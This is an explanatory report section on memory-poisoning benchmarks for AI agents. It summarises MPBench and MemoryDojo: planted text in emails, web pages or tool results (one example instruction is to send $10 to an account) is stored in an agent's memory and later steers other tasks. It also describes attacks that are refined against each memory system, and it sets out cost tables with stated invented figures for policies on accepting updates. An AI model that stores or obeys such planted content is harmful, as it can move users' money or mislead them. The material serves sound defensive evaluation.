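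### What poisoning tests measure

Two large tests from 2026 follow planted text from its arrival to its effect on later tasks.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases. In each case, an agent encounters planted text while doing a task such as reading email or browsing a website. The researchers check whether the agent has stored the text, then make a related request in a later session and check whether the stored text affects the response. They tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B.

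MPBench counts an attack as successful once the agent has stored the planted content, even if the agent never acts on it. By this measure, the average attack success rate was 50.46%, with 34% for OpenClaw and 67% for HERMES. Of the planted items each agent stored, 17% affected a later response from OpenClaw and 65% affected one from HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives the share of all attacks that affected a later response, which was about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

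The attack most like a false update presents an invented fact as ordinary information, without any instruction. OpenClaw stored 8% of these invented facts and HERMES stored 65%. Dash and colleagues attribute much of the difference to HERMES storing information more freely. Storing more freely might also help HERMES pick up genuine changes, but MPBench doesn't measure this. It uses its 2,997 harmless examples only to measure how often attack detectors raise false alarms.

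*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares five memory systems on 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks each, involving office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. The experimenters plant one instruction in a single tool result, such as to send $10 to a certain account, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks.

They used both a plain instruction and one adapted to each memory system. A language model adapted the instruction by reading a description of the memory system, trying out wordings in a separate practice environment and revising them based on the results. The next table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna on sequences of tasks of the same kind.

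| Memory system | Later tasks affected: plain / adapted | Sequences affected at least once: plain / adapted |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 21% / 44% | 46% / 71% |
| Graphiti | 8% / 9% | 25% / 30% |
| Letta | 15% / 46% | 17% / 51% |
| Mem0 | 8% / 21% | 15% / 40% |
| Memora | 20% / 30% | 39% / 67% |

Letta had a smaller share of affected tasks than A-Mem or Memora with the plain instruction, but the largest share of all with the adapted one. A developer who tested memory systems with only the plain instruction could easily pick the wrong system.

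The timing of the attack also mattered. When the adapted instruction arrived halfway through the sequence instead of during the first task, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46% to 7% for Letta but rose from 21% to 25% for Mem0. An agent with an empty memory may therefore respond differently from one that has been in use for months.

MemoryDojo also records how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and, in some sequences, whether it can answer a question about earlier conversations. Yang and colleagues chose only 5 of the 31 conversation histories to test updated knowledge, and they give no separate score for those 5. Like MPBench, MemoryDojo therefore doesn't show how many genuine updates an agent accepts.

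### Choosing between policies

A developer who knows both error rates still has to decide which errors are worse. The next two tables use invented figures to compare three policies. The first accepts the newest report, the second accepts only reports from a few trusted channels, and the third looks for independent evidence before accepting any report, at a cost of $10 each time.

| Policy | False updates accepted | Genuine updates missed | Accuracy if 5% of reports are false | Accuracy if 50% are false |
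|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest report | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Trusted channels | 2% | 60% | 43% | 69% |
| Check first | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |

If a share *a* of reports is false, the average cost per report is

*a* × *F* × *c*<sub>F</sub> + (1 − *a*) × *M* × *c*<sub>M</sub> + *k*,

where *c*<sub>F</sub> is the cost of accepting a false update, *c*<sub>M</sub> the cost of missing a genuine one and *k* the cost of checking. The next table applies this formula to three situations. For the prepaid order, a false update costs $5,000 and a missed one $200, as in the earlier example. For a draft list that a colleague will review, either error costs $20. The third situation is a warning that the current supplier's bearings are unsafe, where missing a genuine warning costs $5,000 and acting on a false one costs $200.

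| Situation | Share of false reports | Newest report | Trusted channels | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid order | 0.1% | **$5** | $120 | $20 |
| Prepaid order | 5% | $250 | $119 | **$32** |
| Prepaid order | 50% | $2,500 | **$110** | $140 |
| Draft list | 5% | **$1** | $11 | $11 |
| Draft list | 50% | $10 | **$6** | $11 |
| Safety warning | 50% | **$100** | $1,502 | $140 |

When 5% of reports are false, the first and third policies are equally accurate, but the first costs nearly eight times as much for a prepaid order. When half the reports are false, checking first is far more accurate than relying on trusted channels, but it costs more for a prepaid order because the few false updates it accepts are so expensive. For the safety warning, believing the newest report is the cheapest policy even when half the reports are false.

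For prepaid orders, checking first is cheapest when between about 0.4% and 38% of reports are false. A developer who isn't sure of the share can still choose to check first with some confidence if all the plausible values lie within that range. The share may change once the assistant is in use, as attackers learn which policy it follows.
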